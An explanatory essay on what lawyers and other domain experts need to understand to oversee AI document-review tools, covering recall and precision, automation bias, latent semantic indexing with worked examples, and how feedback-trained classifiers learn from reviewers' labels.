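# What Domain Experts Must Understand About an Algorithm to Oversee an AI Tool

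## What experts are asked to oversee and what they might need to know

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI tool and can correct, override or stop it. In law, medicine and similar fields, that person is usually a domain expert, someone skilled in the work the tool supports but not necessarily in computing. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and professions the Act doesn't cover also treat it as a safeguard. There is much less agreement about what the overseer has to know about the tool. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who propose oversight typically don't specify what it involves.

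A senior litigator defending a company in a large American lawsuit may be asked for every document on some subject when the company holds hundreds of thousands that might qualify. The litigator will not read them. Software sorts them, colleagues check some of the results, and a lawyer signs the response. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that signature certifies that the response was made after a reasonable inquiry. The senior litigator is responsible for making the response complete and accurate, as *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) points out, so the senior litigator's idea of relevance is the one that counts.

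People may now read only a small share of the documents that an AI tool reviews. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which a federal magistrate judge in California decided in the summer of 2026, LinkedIn filtered its files with twenty-five search strings and then let a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, make the final decision on which documents to hand over. People reviewed samples of the tool's decisions. The plaintiffs asked for error estimates, citing the size of the task, some 204,444 documents. The judge refused because they had shown no specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) interprets the decision as a sign that courts will treat such tools like any other search method. If that is right, opponents will seldom get to inspect the tool's error rate, and the lawyers who use it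 will have to do most of the checking.

### Recall and precision

The judge classed Relativity aiR as technology-assisted review, in which software extends human relevance judgements to sort a large document collection. In older forms, a lawyer labels some documents and the software learns to imitate the labels. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) reports that generative tools have since moved into regular use. Lawyers measure both kinds of tool with the same two numbers.

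Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, of which 200 are relevant. The software picks out 250, and 150 of those are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found, which is 150 of 200, or 75%. Precision is the share of the found documents that are relevant, which is 150 of 250, or 60%. Recall usually matters more in litigation, since parties typically request "all" the evidence on a point, but very low precision is also harmful. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) cites an airline antitrust case in which one defendant's production had 97% recall but 17% precision. Only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents produced were responsive.

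In a real case, nobody would know that 200 documents were relevant. The fifty missed documents are among the 9,750 that the software set aside, roughly one in 195, so a random sample of 400 set-aside documents would include about two of the missed ones. Other measures can make the result look better than it is. The software in this example labelled 98.5% of the collection correctly but missed a quarter of the relevant documents.

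Searchers also cannot judge by intuition what share of the relevant documents they have found. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had 20%. Their precision was 79%, meaning most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and they took that as a sign that they had missed little.

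### The overseer's tasks

"Overseeing the tool" covers several jobs, and they do not obviously call for the same knowledge.

Someone has to choose the tool and set it up. When Grossman and Cormack wrote, no recognised body certified review software, so lawyers had to vet it themselves, preferably by its results on past collections for which reviewers had already established the right answers. To do that, they must be able to interpret test results. To set up the search, they must understand how its stages combine. If keywords catch 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 70% of those, and human reviewers correctly label 70% of what reaches them, the search recovers only 34% of the relevant documents. A lawyer can work this out without knowing how the software works internally. Choosing between products is harder, because Grossman and Cormack also rank them by learning algorithm,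 and a buyer who cannot tell one algorithm from another can make little use of the ranking.

Many tools then need examples, and generative ones need written instructions. Both draw on the lawyer's expertise, which the tool lacks. From 2006 to 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a research exercise, the TREC Legal Track, in which teams of computer scientists searched large collections in answer to mock legal requests. From 2008 an experienced litigator, the "Topic Authority", explained to the teams what each request covered and made the final decision on disputed samples. Delgado and colleagues found that some teams attributed their low recall to consulting the litigator too little. How much the litigator should know about how the software uses examples is a separate question.

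Judging single outputs looks most like ordinary professional work: the lawyer reads a document and agrees or disagrees with its label. A disagreement does not prove that the software is wrong, because competent reviewers also disagree with each other. Grossman and Cormack estimate that when two equally competent teams review the same collection, each will confirm at most about 70% of the documents the other labelled responsive. The better-known danger is that the lawyer disagrees too rarely because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite contrary evidence. In document review, the larger problem is relying on the absence of a label, since nobody has a reason to open a document that the software has passed over. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that the bias is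 especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to attend to something else.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this from trust, which is an attitude, and from mere agreement. A final score can hide how a person relied on the tool. Suppose a tool labels 100 documents, 90 of them correctly. One lawyer accepts every label and ends with 90 correct. Another overturns 20 labels, ten wrong and ten right, and also ends with 90. The first lawyer over-relied on the tool by accepting its ten errors, while the second caught those errors but under-relied on it by rejecting ten correct labels.

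Checking overall performance mostly requires sampling. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that recall measures the whole search effort and has little to do with the technology behind it, so the same check works for keywords, software or a team of junior lawyers. Andrew Peck, the judge who wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review, said in 2011 that he might be "less interested in the science behind the 'black box'" than in whether it produced high recall and precision. But after the judge in a mock hearing at a 2026 legal technology conference accepted generative review because of its validation statistics, Cameron (2026), in *Comment*, called the reliance on those familiar numbers "precisely the problem". The complaint has some merit, because a recall of 75% does not show which quarter of the relevant documents is missing, and the missing documents could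 be the ones that decide the case.

Finally, someone must be able to stop using the tool for some or all cases. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool for the conditions it handles badly and reports the fault to the vendor. Making that decision requires judging what level of performance is unacceptable and how well the work would go without the tool.

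One person doesn't have to do all of this. In the same hospital, a radiologist can correct individual reports while a safety officer monitors the overall results for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. Sterz and colleagues define oversight more narrowly, excluding the monitoring of system performance. Their definition seems too narrow for a lawyer who signs for an entire document production, because such monitoring is the best way to learn about the documents that no one opened.

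Knowledge is only one of the things an overseer needs, so ignorance of the tool is only one possible reason for oversight to fail. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Reviewers with a few seconds per document lack the time to use what they know. Overseers lack the power to change the outcome if the stop button does nothing or a manager ignores their objections. Employers can also discourage oversight by rewarding fast acceptance of AI outputs or demanding a written report for every override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that dull or badly designed jobs reduce overseers' motivation to look closely. These conditions can affect one another. In the drone-monitoring experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful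 choice of action also felt less knowledgeable.

### Knowing what a tool does and knowing how it works

People who say that an overseer should "understand the AI" may mean behavioural or technical understanding. Behavioural understanding is knowing what a tool does with which inputs, and how often and where it errs. Technical understanding is knowing how the tool turns inputs into outputs.

Suppose a paralegal has used one review tool on thirty cases. She knows that it does well on contracts and formal letters, tends to miss messages in which traders refer to a deal by a nickname, and flags far too many newsletters, but she can't explain why. She has behavioural understanding of the tool without technical understanding. An engineer who can write out the tool's learning algorithm and explain how it computes a score has technical understanding. But if he has never seen a trader's messages and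 lacks behavioural understanding, he can't look through a hundred documents from a new case and pick out the ten that the tool will get wrong.

Real people have some of both kinds of knowledge, and one kind can lead to the other. The engineer could deduce some errors from the design. For example, software that compares only words can't interpret a photograph. The paralegal's knowledge comes from past cases, a weakness the engineer's may not share. If the vendor changes the model, or the next client writes in another language, her expectations may be wrong without her noticing. The value of technical understanding depends largely on whether it helps in such unfamiliar conditions, because in familiar ones a record of past errors might be enough.

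A tool's performance record can be quite specific. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared Relativity aiR with human reviewers and found 89% recall and 85% precision on relevance, but more mixed results when the tool sorted documents by legal issue. From this result, a lawyer can learn to check the issue labels more carefully without learning how language models work.

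The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between understanding how a tool behaves and understanding its algorithm. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight increasingly requires "AI-specific technical competencies", but their examples, understanding model behaviour and error modes, both concern how the tool behaves. Sterz and colleagues ask that the overseer sufficiently understand what the system is doing, what state it is in and what an intervention would achieve, and add that this knowledge need not be perfect. In many settings, a person could meet that standard without being able to describe the algorithm.

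### The argument for understanding the algorithm

The case for teaching domain experts about algorithms can be set out as a chain of four premises:

1. Oversight requires noticing errors and acting on them.
2. Noticing errors requires expectations about where they fall.
3. Those expectations require understanding the algorithm, and not only the domain.
4. Training can supply that understanding.

Any of the four could be false, but if they all hold, an organisation that puts an untrained expert in charge of an AI tool has oversight in name only and knows what to do about it.

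Some forms of oversight depend very little on the overseer noticing errors. A tool may hand a case over to a person whenever its confidence is low, or a fixed rule may send every tenth case to a second reader. If these arrangements prevented as much harm as an alert expert does, the premise that oversight requires noticing errors would be false, or would hold only where no one has built such a mechanism. The people who design the mechanism would still need to know something about the tool's errors.

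The claim about expectations would be wrong if people who checked at random, or who checked everything carefully, caught as many errors as people who knew where to look. It looks doubtful for one of the overseer's tasks, validating a search. Grossman and Cormack want an independent reviewer to do this without knowing which documents the software selected, so that expectations don't bias the judgement. The claim is more plausible when there is too much to check. Nobody can reread 204,444 documents, so someone has to decide which few hundred to look at again.

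Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, whose meaning depends on the kind of understanding it refers to. On the behavioural reading, experts cannot work out where a particular tool goes wrong from legal or medical skill alone. There is some reason to believe this, since tasks that are hard for people need not be hard for software. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading AI systems as "jagged", strong on some difficult tasks and weak on some that seem simpler. The behavioural reading would be refuted if experts who knew nothing about a tool caught its errors as well as experts who had studied its record. The technical reading makes the stronger claim that an expert must know the tool's mechanism. It would be refuted if people who had seen only a tool's successes and failures predicted new errors as well as people who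 had also learned how it works. Psychologists have compared such groups for decades in research on mental models, which are people's internal pictures of a system. A fair comparison would include unfamiliar cases, where knowing the mechanism is most likely to help.

The premise would be refuted if training left people better informed but no better at the job. Quiz scores and confidence are therefore weak evidence that a course works. Studies should measure appropriate reliance, meaning whether experts accept the tool's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. They need to measure both because a course that teaches experts to distrust the tool will raise the number of errors they catch, but may raise the number of correct outputs they reject by just as much. Evidence that AI-literacy training works does not show that tool-specific training works, or the reverse, because the first gives general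 instruction about how AI works, what it can do and how it fails, while the second gives instruction and practice on one tool's behaviour, including its errors.

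## What latent semantic indexing does and what its user should know

Latent semantic indexing (LSI) compares texts by patterns in which words occur together, so a search can find a document that shares no words with the query. The algorithm is short enough for a lawyer to work through by hand on a small example, which makes it a good test of the claim that an overseer must know how a tool works. One can derive from the algorithm what a user should expect, then ask whether the user could have learned the same things just by trying LSI.

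### From Bellcore to document review

Researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, and at two universities developed LSI in the late 1980s because someone who searches for one word misses documents that use another word for the same thing. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) reported that two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time.

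Relativity, the company behind the generative tool in the LinkedIn case, rebuilt its analytics software for a launch in 2008 and expected it to catch on quickly. Robertson, in *Our History with Analytics in e-Discovery Part 1*, recalls that wider use came only in 2011. The software used LSI for clustering, which groups similar documents without instruction; for categorisation, which sorts documents by their closeness to chosen examples; and for Assisted Review, where the examples were documents that lawyers had coded. Bradford (2021), in *Lessons Learned from 20 Years of Implementing LSI Applications*, calls LSI "the dominant paradigm in electronic document discovery", though Bradford built such systems professionally.

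Lawyers still use LSI, but for a narrower range of tasks. Relativity's *Analytics indexes*, a manual page updated in June 2026, says that the company's conceptual indexes use LSI to support clustering, categorisation and searches by concept. To predict relevance, the company's cloud product now has a separate tool, Review Center, and the server edition of that page describes a classifier trained on reviewers' labels. Venio Systems, another vendor, claims on its blog that most conceptual search engines for litigation use LSI, but this is weak evidence of market share.

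Legal sources differ on what LSI is. ACC Docket's *There is Nothing to Fear from Technology Assisted Review*, written for in-house counsel, describes it as a popular review algorithm, while Brown (2016), in *Peeking inside the Black Box*, says it is a technique used inside review systems. Both descriptions could arise from a system like Assisted Review, where LSI measured how close documents were to each other and a further rule gave each document the category of the examples near it. A lawyer who hears that a product "uses LSI" should therefore also ask what assigns the categories.

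### How the algorithm works

The software first builds a term-document matrix, a table with a row for each word and a column for each document. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the document. The table does not record word order.

Next the software weights the counts, so that repetition and very common words matter less. One standard formula is log(count + 1) × (1 − entropy). Because of the logarithm, ten occurrences of a word count about three and a half times as much as one. Entropy measures how evenly a word is spread over the collection, from 0 if it occurs in a single document to 1 if it occurs equally often in all of them, in which case the word has no weight.

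The main step is singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table X as a product of three others, X = TSDᵀ. This splits the table into components, each of which is a pattern with a set of weights for the words (a column of T), a set of weights for the documents (a column of D) and a singular value (an entry in S) that measures the pattern's strength. All the components together reproduce the table exactly. LSI keeps only the k strongest (100 by default in Relativity), which gives the closest approximation to the table that k components allow. Each word and document then has k coordinates, which give it a position in a k-dimensional space.

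To search, the software treats the query as a short new document and places it at the weighted average of its words' positions. A user can also search with an example document, which the software places the same way. The software then ranks the collection by cosine similarity to the query, which is the cosine of the angle between two positions, measured from the origin. It is 1 when two texts lie in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

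Deerwester and colleagues demonstrated the method on nine titles of technical memos, five about human-computer interaction and four about a branch of mathematics. The query "human computer interaction" shares a word with only three of the five relevant titles. With two components, LSI placed all five close to the query and none of the other four. The two relevant titles that share no word with the query contain "user", which appears with "computer" in another title. The researchers chose titles that would work with two components, so the demonstration explains the method but is not evidence of its accuracy.

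The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Latent Semantic Analysis* (Dumais, 2004) reports a test on 1,033 medical abstracts in which LSI's precision at 50% recall was 68%, against 40% for plain word matching. On some other collections LSI did no better than word matching, for reasons Dumais called unclear. A lawyer therefore can't assume that LSI will beat keyword search on a new case, and should try both on documents whose relevance is already known.

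### A worked example

Suppose a collection has three documents. Document 1 contains "approved, loan", document 2 "rejected, loan" and document 3 "invoice, payment". For simplicity, the example uses raw counts and includes words that occur in only one document, which a real index would often leave out.

The decomposition gives three components, with singular values √3, √2 and 1. The strongest represents what the two loan documents share, and the next represents the invoice document. The weakest is the contrast between documents 1 and 2, with a positive weight for "approved" and an equal negative weight for "rejected". If k is 2, the software discards that contrast, and the table changes as follows.

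| Word | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |
| rejected | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |
| loan | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| invoice | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| payment | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Documents 1 and 2 originally had a cosine of 0.5, but their columns are now identical, so their cosine is 1. The query vector for "rejected" points in the same direction as both, so a search for that word returns the approved loan with a cosine of 1.

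If we now replace "approved" with "car", "rejected" with "automobile" and "loan" with "engine", every number stays the same, and a search for "car" finds the document about an automobile. Deerwester and colleagues, who invented LSI, note that documents with somewhat different words can end up with the same coordinates, and call this "just the property we need". But the step that joins synonyms also joins opposites, because in both cases two words occur beside the same third word, and the counts contain nothing to tell the cases apart.

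The claim that working LSI tools confuse opposites is inferred from this arithmetic, not measured. The effect is probably weaker in a real case. Letters refusing a loan may also contain "regret" and "appeal", and if enough of them do, one of the components the software keeps may separate them from the approvals. A lawyer who needs the refusals should still use LSI only to gather the loan decisions, then find the refusals among them with keywords or by reading.

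### What a user can predict, and how it compares with experience

The most useful check on such predictions comes from 1992, when Dumais entered LSI in the first Text Retrieval Conference, the research exercise that later led to the TREC Legal Track. The collection held about 743,000 documents. In *LSI meets TREC*, Dumais examined a selection of LSI's errors and tried to explain them.

**Word order and negation.** LSI ignores word order, so "the bank sued the broker" and "the broker sued the bank" produce the same column of counts. Negation is a worse problem, because naming a subject to exclude it pulls the query towards documents about that subject. About 20% of the conference's search topics contained an explicit negation. One was for articles on computer-aided crime, excluding those that merely mentioned the spread of a virus. The first twenty documents that LSI returned were all about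 computer viruses. LSI also ignored "and", so it sometimes returned articles on only one of two required subjects. Users should describe only what they want, then apply exclusions and combinations with an ordinary keyword search. Relativity's *Conceptual analytics* points users to a different set of functions for comparing drafts of a contract, where word order matters.

**Numbers and abbreviations.** The decomposition allows a number to have a row in the table, but Relativity's software removes numbers before building the index, along with symbols and any word that begins with a digit. Dumais lost "U.S." and "AT&T" because the software dropped punctuation and then single letters. Users should search for amounts, dates, account numbers and part numbers by keyword, and check that the parties' names are in the index.

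LSI gives each word only one position, however many things the word refers to. Bradford found that LSI merges the hundreds of people called John in a large collection, which creates false associations among their documents. Marking each full name as a single unit before indexing greatly improved the results. Phrases cause the same problem. In a collection of 1.6 million news articles, the query "rare earth element" returned terms from astronomy because "earth" dominated the average of the three words' positions.

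Searches for rare names fail for another reason. Deerwester and colleagues note that a word found in only one document has little or no effect on the components, and many systems drop such words entirely. It is safe to infer that a witness mentioned in two emails will be hard to find by concept. Lawyers should search for names by keyword and ask the vendor whether the software treats a full name as one unit.

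**Very short texts.** Latent semantic indexing places a two-word email at the average of its two words' positions, so changing one word can move the email a long way. Relativity advises against building the index from documents under 0.2 kilobytes, roughly two hundred characters, and its *Concept searching* describes the results of single-word queries as "broad and unreliable". In litigation, the most damaging message may be as short as "Fine, do it", so a lawyer should review short messages separately, by sender, date and conversation.

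Averaging also hides passages in long documents. Dumais examined relevant documents that LSI had missed and found that about 40% were mainly about something else, with only a small relevant section. LSI will place a ninety-page agreement with one indemnity clause near other agreements, far from a query about indemnities. Bradford's remedy is to split long documents and index each section separately.

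LSI's coordinates depend on every document used to build the index. Suppose the collection in the worked example held three copies each of documents 1 and 2. The singular values would become 3, √3 and √2, making the contrast between "approved" and "rejected" stronger than the invoice component. With k still at 2, the software would separate approvals from rejections but reduce every entry for document 3 to zero. This is one reason to remove duplicates and standard footers before building the index.

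Dumais saw this effect on a large scale. For practical reasons, the team had divided the documents into nine sets and indexed each separately. The general news set contained few articles about computers, so its index had few components to tell them apart, and they all scored high on any computer query. In the computer magazines, most components described differences among computer subjects, so the scores were lower but separated the articles better. When Dumais merged the result lists, the news articles crowded out the magazine articles. On one topic, IBM's software standards, LSI found 19 relevant articles at first and 175 after Dumais took a larger share of the results from the magazines.

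A score of 70 in one index does not mean the same as 70 in another, so the lawyer should not reuse last year's cut-off score on a new case or merge ranked lists from separate indexes. Relativity tells users that its rank measures distance and is not a percentage of relevance. New documents can make an index out of date. Relativity recommends adding them to the set used to build the index if they introduce new subjects or exceed roughly 10% to 30% of the collection.

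**The number of components.** In the worked example, keeping all three components would preserve the contrast between "car" and "automobile", so a search for one would no longer find the other. Keeping only one would lose the invoice. In theory, a middle value works best, but the exact value has to be found by testing. Accuracy on the medical abstracts peaked at about 90 components, and Relativity reports diminishing returns above 300. Bradford's teams chose the number by testing different values on a small set of items they already knew were related. A lawyer could give the vendor such a set, for instance twenty pairs of documents that belong together, and ask for a comparison of settings.

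In categorisation, the software uses each example as a separate query and collects the documents near it. An example that covers two subjects falls between them and may represent neither, and two nearly identical examples collect almost the same documents. Relativity's *Analytics categorization sets* therefore recommends examples of one or two full paragraphs on a single subject, with at least five to twenty per category. It also advises lawyers never to choose an example for its metadata. If the example is a letter that is privileged only because a lawyer sent it, the software will collect letters about the same subject, whoever sent them.

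Bad examples worsen LSI's results. For one conference topic, military interest in virtual reality, the only document marked relevant was an article about Denmark, nuclear policy and NATO. With that article as the query, LSI found nothing relevant on virtual reality. Inconsistent examples seem to matter too, although the evidence is a vendor's anecdote. KMWorld's *The New Axiom of Computer-assisted Review* describes a case manager who kept a firm's partners in a conference room over several weekends until they agreed on the issues. Reviewers then disagreed with the software much less often.

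### What testing reveals, and what the mechanism reveals sooner

A user with no technical understanding could discover several of these facts in an afternoon. They could search for an invoice number known to be in the collection and see that the index ignores numbers, then try a few single-word queries and see how loose the results are. Even the inventors can find the best value of k only by testing.

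Knowing the mathematics would not reveal some of the practical faults. For example, the software removes numbers and the name "AT&T" while cleaning the text, before the decomposition begins. Dumais lost "AT&T" this way despite having helped to invent LSI. To avoid such losses, a lawyer needs the manual's list of what the software removes.

Knowing how LSI works is more useful where ordinary tests would be falsely reassuring. Someone trying out a concept search tests synonyms, sees "automobile" come back for "car", and has no reason to try opposites. The wrong results are also hard to notice, because an approved loan looks like a sensible answer to a question about loans. A person who knows that LSI treats words as similar when they appear in similar contexts would think to test "approved" against "rejected" early on.

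Missed passages in long documents are also hard to discover through use, because the searcher never sees them. A random sample of the documents the search didn't return might include one, but the lawyer could easily take it for bad luck. A lawyer who knows that LSI averages each document into one position can identify the cause and look for a remedy. The effects of changes in the collection are even harder to discover, because the test itself goes out of date. A lawyer may test the tool carefully in January, receive 200,000 engineering files in March, and keep relying on January's results. Only someone who knows that LSI derives its coordinates from the collection has a reason to repeat the test.

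Users can derive nearly all of the useful warnings about LSI from three facts, without matrix algebra: it counts words without regard to order, it gives each document a single average position, and it learns which words are related only from the documents used to build the index. Brown argues that lawyers need "at least some technical understanding" of review software. That seems right for LSI, though a few sentences would cover what they need.

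More detail can mislead if it is wrong or outdated. ACC Docket tells in-house lawyers that LSI needs too much computing power for large document sets. Bradford reports that indexes of tens of millions of documents are now routine, and that LSI represents related words more accurately as a collection grows. A lawyer who relied on the older warning would avoid LSI for large document sets, which suit it best.

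Even someone who fully understands the algorithm cannot explain some of its errors. Dumais could not say why LSI had returned about 20% of the irrelevant documents in the failure analysis. Each document's position depends on indirect associations across the whole collection, which nobody can trace by eye. Bradford adds that a puzzling result is sometimes the most valuable one, because it shows a connection the user did not know about. His teams highlighted the passages closest in meaning to the query so that users could judge whether a strange result was an error or a discovery.

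## How a classifier learns from an expert's judgements

A feedback-trained classifier predicts whether a document is relevant, a reviewer agrees or disagrees, and the answer changes its next predictions. It needs this feedback throughout, unlike latent semantic indexing, which identifies related words without any help from its user. Because the judgements of the lawyer who oversees the classifier also train it, the lawyer can introduce errors as well as catch them.

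### The feedback loop

Cormack and Grossman (2015) describe one version of the loop in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*. They designed it for reviewers who know the subject but not search technology.

1. The lawyer supplies one relevant document, or a description that can stand in for one.
2. The software adds 100 random documents and temporarily treats them as irrelevant, so that it has something to compare the example with.
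3. It trains a classifier on this set, removes the random documents, and scores every document that nobody has read yet.
4. It shows the reviewer the highest-scoring document.
5. The reviewer marks the document relevant or irrelevant, and the software adds that answer to the training set.
6. The software returns to step 2 with a new random hundred and a slightly larger batch (2 documents, then 3, and so on), until the reviewers have found enough.

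Step 2 deliberately introduces some wrong labels. If 1% of the collection is relevant, about one of the random hundred will be relevant, and the software will train on it as not relevant. The software draws a new hundred each round, so such an error soon disappears, but the reviewer's labels stay in the training set until someone corrects them.

The choice of first example seems to matter little. In a pilot on four topics, the researchers started the loop with either a search result, a randomly chosen relevant document, or the text of the legal request. All three versions reached moderate recall with less reading than the researchers' previous method.

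Information scientists call this relevance feedback. Some people call such a classifier "reinforcement-based", but it does not use reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. A program that learns chess from wins and losses works that way. A reward shows how well things went but not what the right move was, whereas a relevance label gives the reviewer's opinion of the right answer for one document. The software also doesn't learn how to choose which documents to show, because it always shows the highest-scoring ones. A reviewer who thinks of labels as rewards might mark a near miss "relevant" to encourage the tool, and would then get more near misses.

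### What one label does

Logistic regression is one of the two learning methods that Grossman and Cormack consider the state of the art for document review. It gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document to get a score. It then turns the score into a probability of relevance with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5. In the simplest form of training, each label changes the weight of every word in the document by

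step size × (label − predicted probability),

where the label is 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant.

Suppose the step size is 1, all the weights start at zero, and the lawyer marks as relevant a document containing "price" and "forecast". The software had predicted a probability of 0.5, so each word's weight rises by 1 − 0.5, to 0.5. The next document contains the same two words and scores 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The lawyer is tired and wrongly marks it irrelevant. Each weight changes by 0 − 0.73 and ends at about −0.23.

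A third document with both words now scores −0.46, a probability of 0.39. A document containing only words that are new to the software scores 0, a probability of 0.5. Documents just like the first relevant one therefore rank below documents the software has no information about. If the reviewer had answered correctly, the weights would have risen to 0.77 and the third document's probability would be 0.82.

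The second label moved the weights further than the first because the prediction was further from it. A mistaken label thus has the largest effect where the tool was confident and right. The weights for the two words also changed equally, although the lawyer may have cared only about "forecast". The software cannot separate the effects of the two words until it has labels for documents that contain one without the other.

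In practice, a single error does much less damage. Review software normally fits the weights to all the labels together, so the latest label does not override the earlier ones. If two identical documents have opposite labels and no other documents contain their words, the fitted probability of the correct label is 0.5. With 9 correct labels and 1 wrong one, it is 0.9, and with 99 correct and 1 wrong, it is 0.99. Real documents also contain hundreds of words, and labels on other documents help determine most of those words' weights.

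Repeated errors don't cancel out. If a reviewer rejects forty of every hundred relevant price forecasts, the software's estimate of the probability that such a forecast is relevant settles at 0.6. If the reviewer rejects all of them, the software will put every similar document at the bottom of the list.

According to Grossman and Cormack, the fear that one bad label will set off a cascade of errors comes from nearest neighbour, an algorithm that vendors often combine with LSI. It gives each document the label of the closest example, so one wrong label passes to every document closest to that example. How much care a single label deserves depends partly on the algorithm, which is another reason to ask the vendor what assigns the categories.

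### Choosing what the reviewer reads

Review tools also differ in how they choose the documents that people label. In one-off training, reviewers label a random sample, the software trains on it and ranks the rest, and reviewers read from the top of the ranking. In uncertainty sampling, reviewers label the documents whose classification is least certain until more labels would no longer improve the software much, and the software then ranks the rest. In continuous active learning, reviewers keep labelling the documents most likely to be relevant, as in the loop above, so training and review are the same activity.

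*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared the three on eight tasks, four from the TREC Legal Track and four from real legal matters. Each collection held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents. A simulated reviewer supplied the labels, using decisions that people had made in earlier reviews. The table shows how many documents the reviewer had to read, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones.

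| Request | Share relevant | Continuous active learning | Uncertainty sampling | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Football and gambling | 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Regulatory request A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
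| Regulatory request B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Subpoena C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Regulatory request D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Random training did badly because relevant documents were rare, so a random sample contained few of them. The last two columns show results for a user who stopped training at the best possible moment, which nobody could have known at the time. This makes uncertainty sampling look almost as good as continuous active learning. On the commodity deals, a user who stopped uncertainty sampling after 2,000 training documents would have had to read 237,000 documents in all. Stopping after 5,000 would have cut that to 7,000.

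Continuous active learning also failed once, when it began with random documents instead of a keyword search. For the request about financial forecasts, only two of the first 1,000 random documents were relevant, and the reviewer had to read 637,000 of the 723,537 documents to reach 75% recall. A lawyer looking for something rare should therefore start the tool with a document known to be relevant, or with the results of a quick search.

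Cormack and Grossman developed continuous active learning and have registered its name as a trademark, so support from other researchers is stronger evidence than their own. *Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016) noted that the method had outperformed the alternatives in every controlled study up to that point.

Later findings are more mixed. *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) concluded that active learning may suit the start of a legal review better than the whole review. In medicine, *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) still uses uncertainty sampling to screen studies because it gave the best classification in earlier simulations.

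Part of the disagreement comes from different goals. Uncertainty sampling is meant to produce a classifier that can label the whole collection well, while continuous active learning is designed to find relevant documents for a reader quickly. Grossman and Cormack recommend continuous active learning when people will read every document before handing it over, and uncertainty sampling or a related method when the software will label most of the collection on its own. A lawyer who knows which is planned can ask the vendor a sensible question without following the mathematics.

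O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested continuous active learning in a live lawsuit over a failed Irish insurance company. Ten barristers searched a set of 169,000 documents, once with Cormack and Grossman's continuous active learning tool and once with a leading commercial tool. The commercial tool filled 70% of its queue with the highest-ranked documents, 20% with middle-ranked ones and 10% with random ones. Continuous active learning had higher recall on all six requests for which the team could compare it, with scores ranging from 0.56 against 0.54 to 0.78 against 0.24. The tools also used different learning algorithms, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gap came from how they chose documents. Cormack and Grossman were also among the researchers on this study.

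### How reviewers change the results

The 2014 simulation suggests that continuous active learning can tolerate scattered errors. On two of the eight tasks, more than half of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked relevant were irrelevant by the final standard, yet the method still reached 75% recall, after 11,000 documents on one task and 4,000 on the other. But all the reviewer's errors on those tasks were in accepting irrelevant documents, so the result is weak evidence about a reviewer who wrongly rejects a whole kind of document.

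Real reviewers also change their minds without noticing. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes how the barristers in the Irish case drifted away from the written criteria. In one four-person review, reviewer A marked 92% of batch 27 relevant but only 3% of batch 35, as expected when relevant documents run out. Reviewer J marked 100% of batch 35 relevant and still marked 86% of batch 47 relevant. J had gradually adopted a much broader idea of relevance, although the correct criteria were in the briefing notes.

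Harbison and colleagues did not measure how J's labels affected the classifier, but the loop suggests that each "relevant" label raises the scores of similar documents, so the tool shows J more of them. J accepts those too, and the review looks productive from the outside. If the four reviewers share one classifier, the others' queues will also fill with documents that fit J's definition.

Briefing barristers together did not prevent such differences. Pairs agreed on between 56% and 97% of the documents they both read, depending on the request. Many disagreements were large. On one request, the two reviewers' ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale for about a fifth of the documents. The team also had each reviewer read 10% of a partner's documents, which revealed drift quickly but did not stop it.

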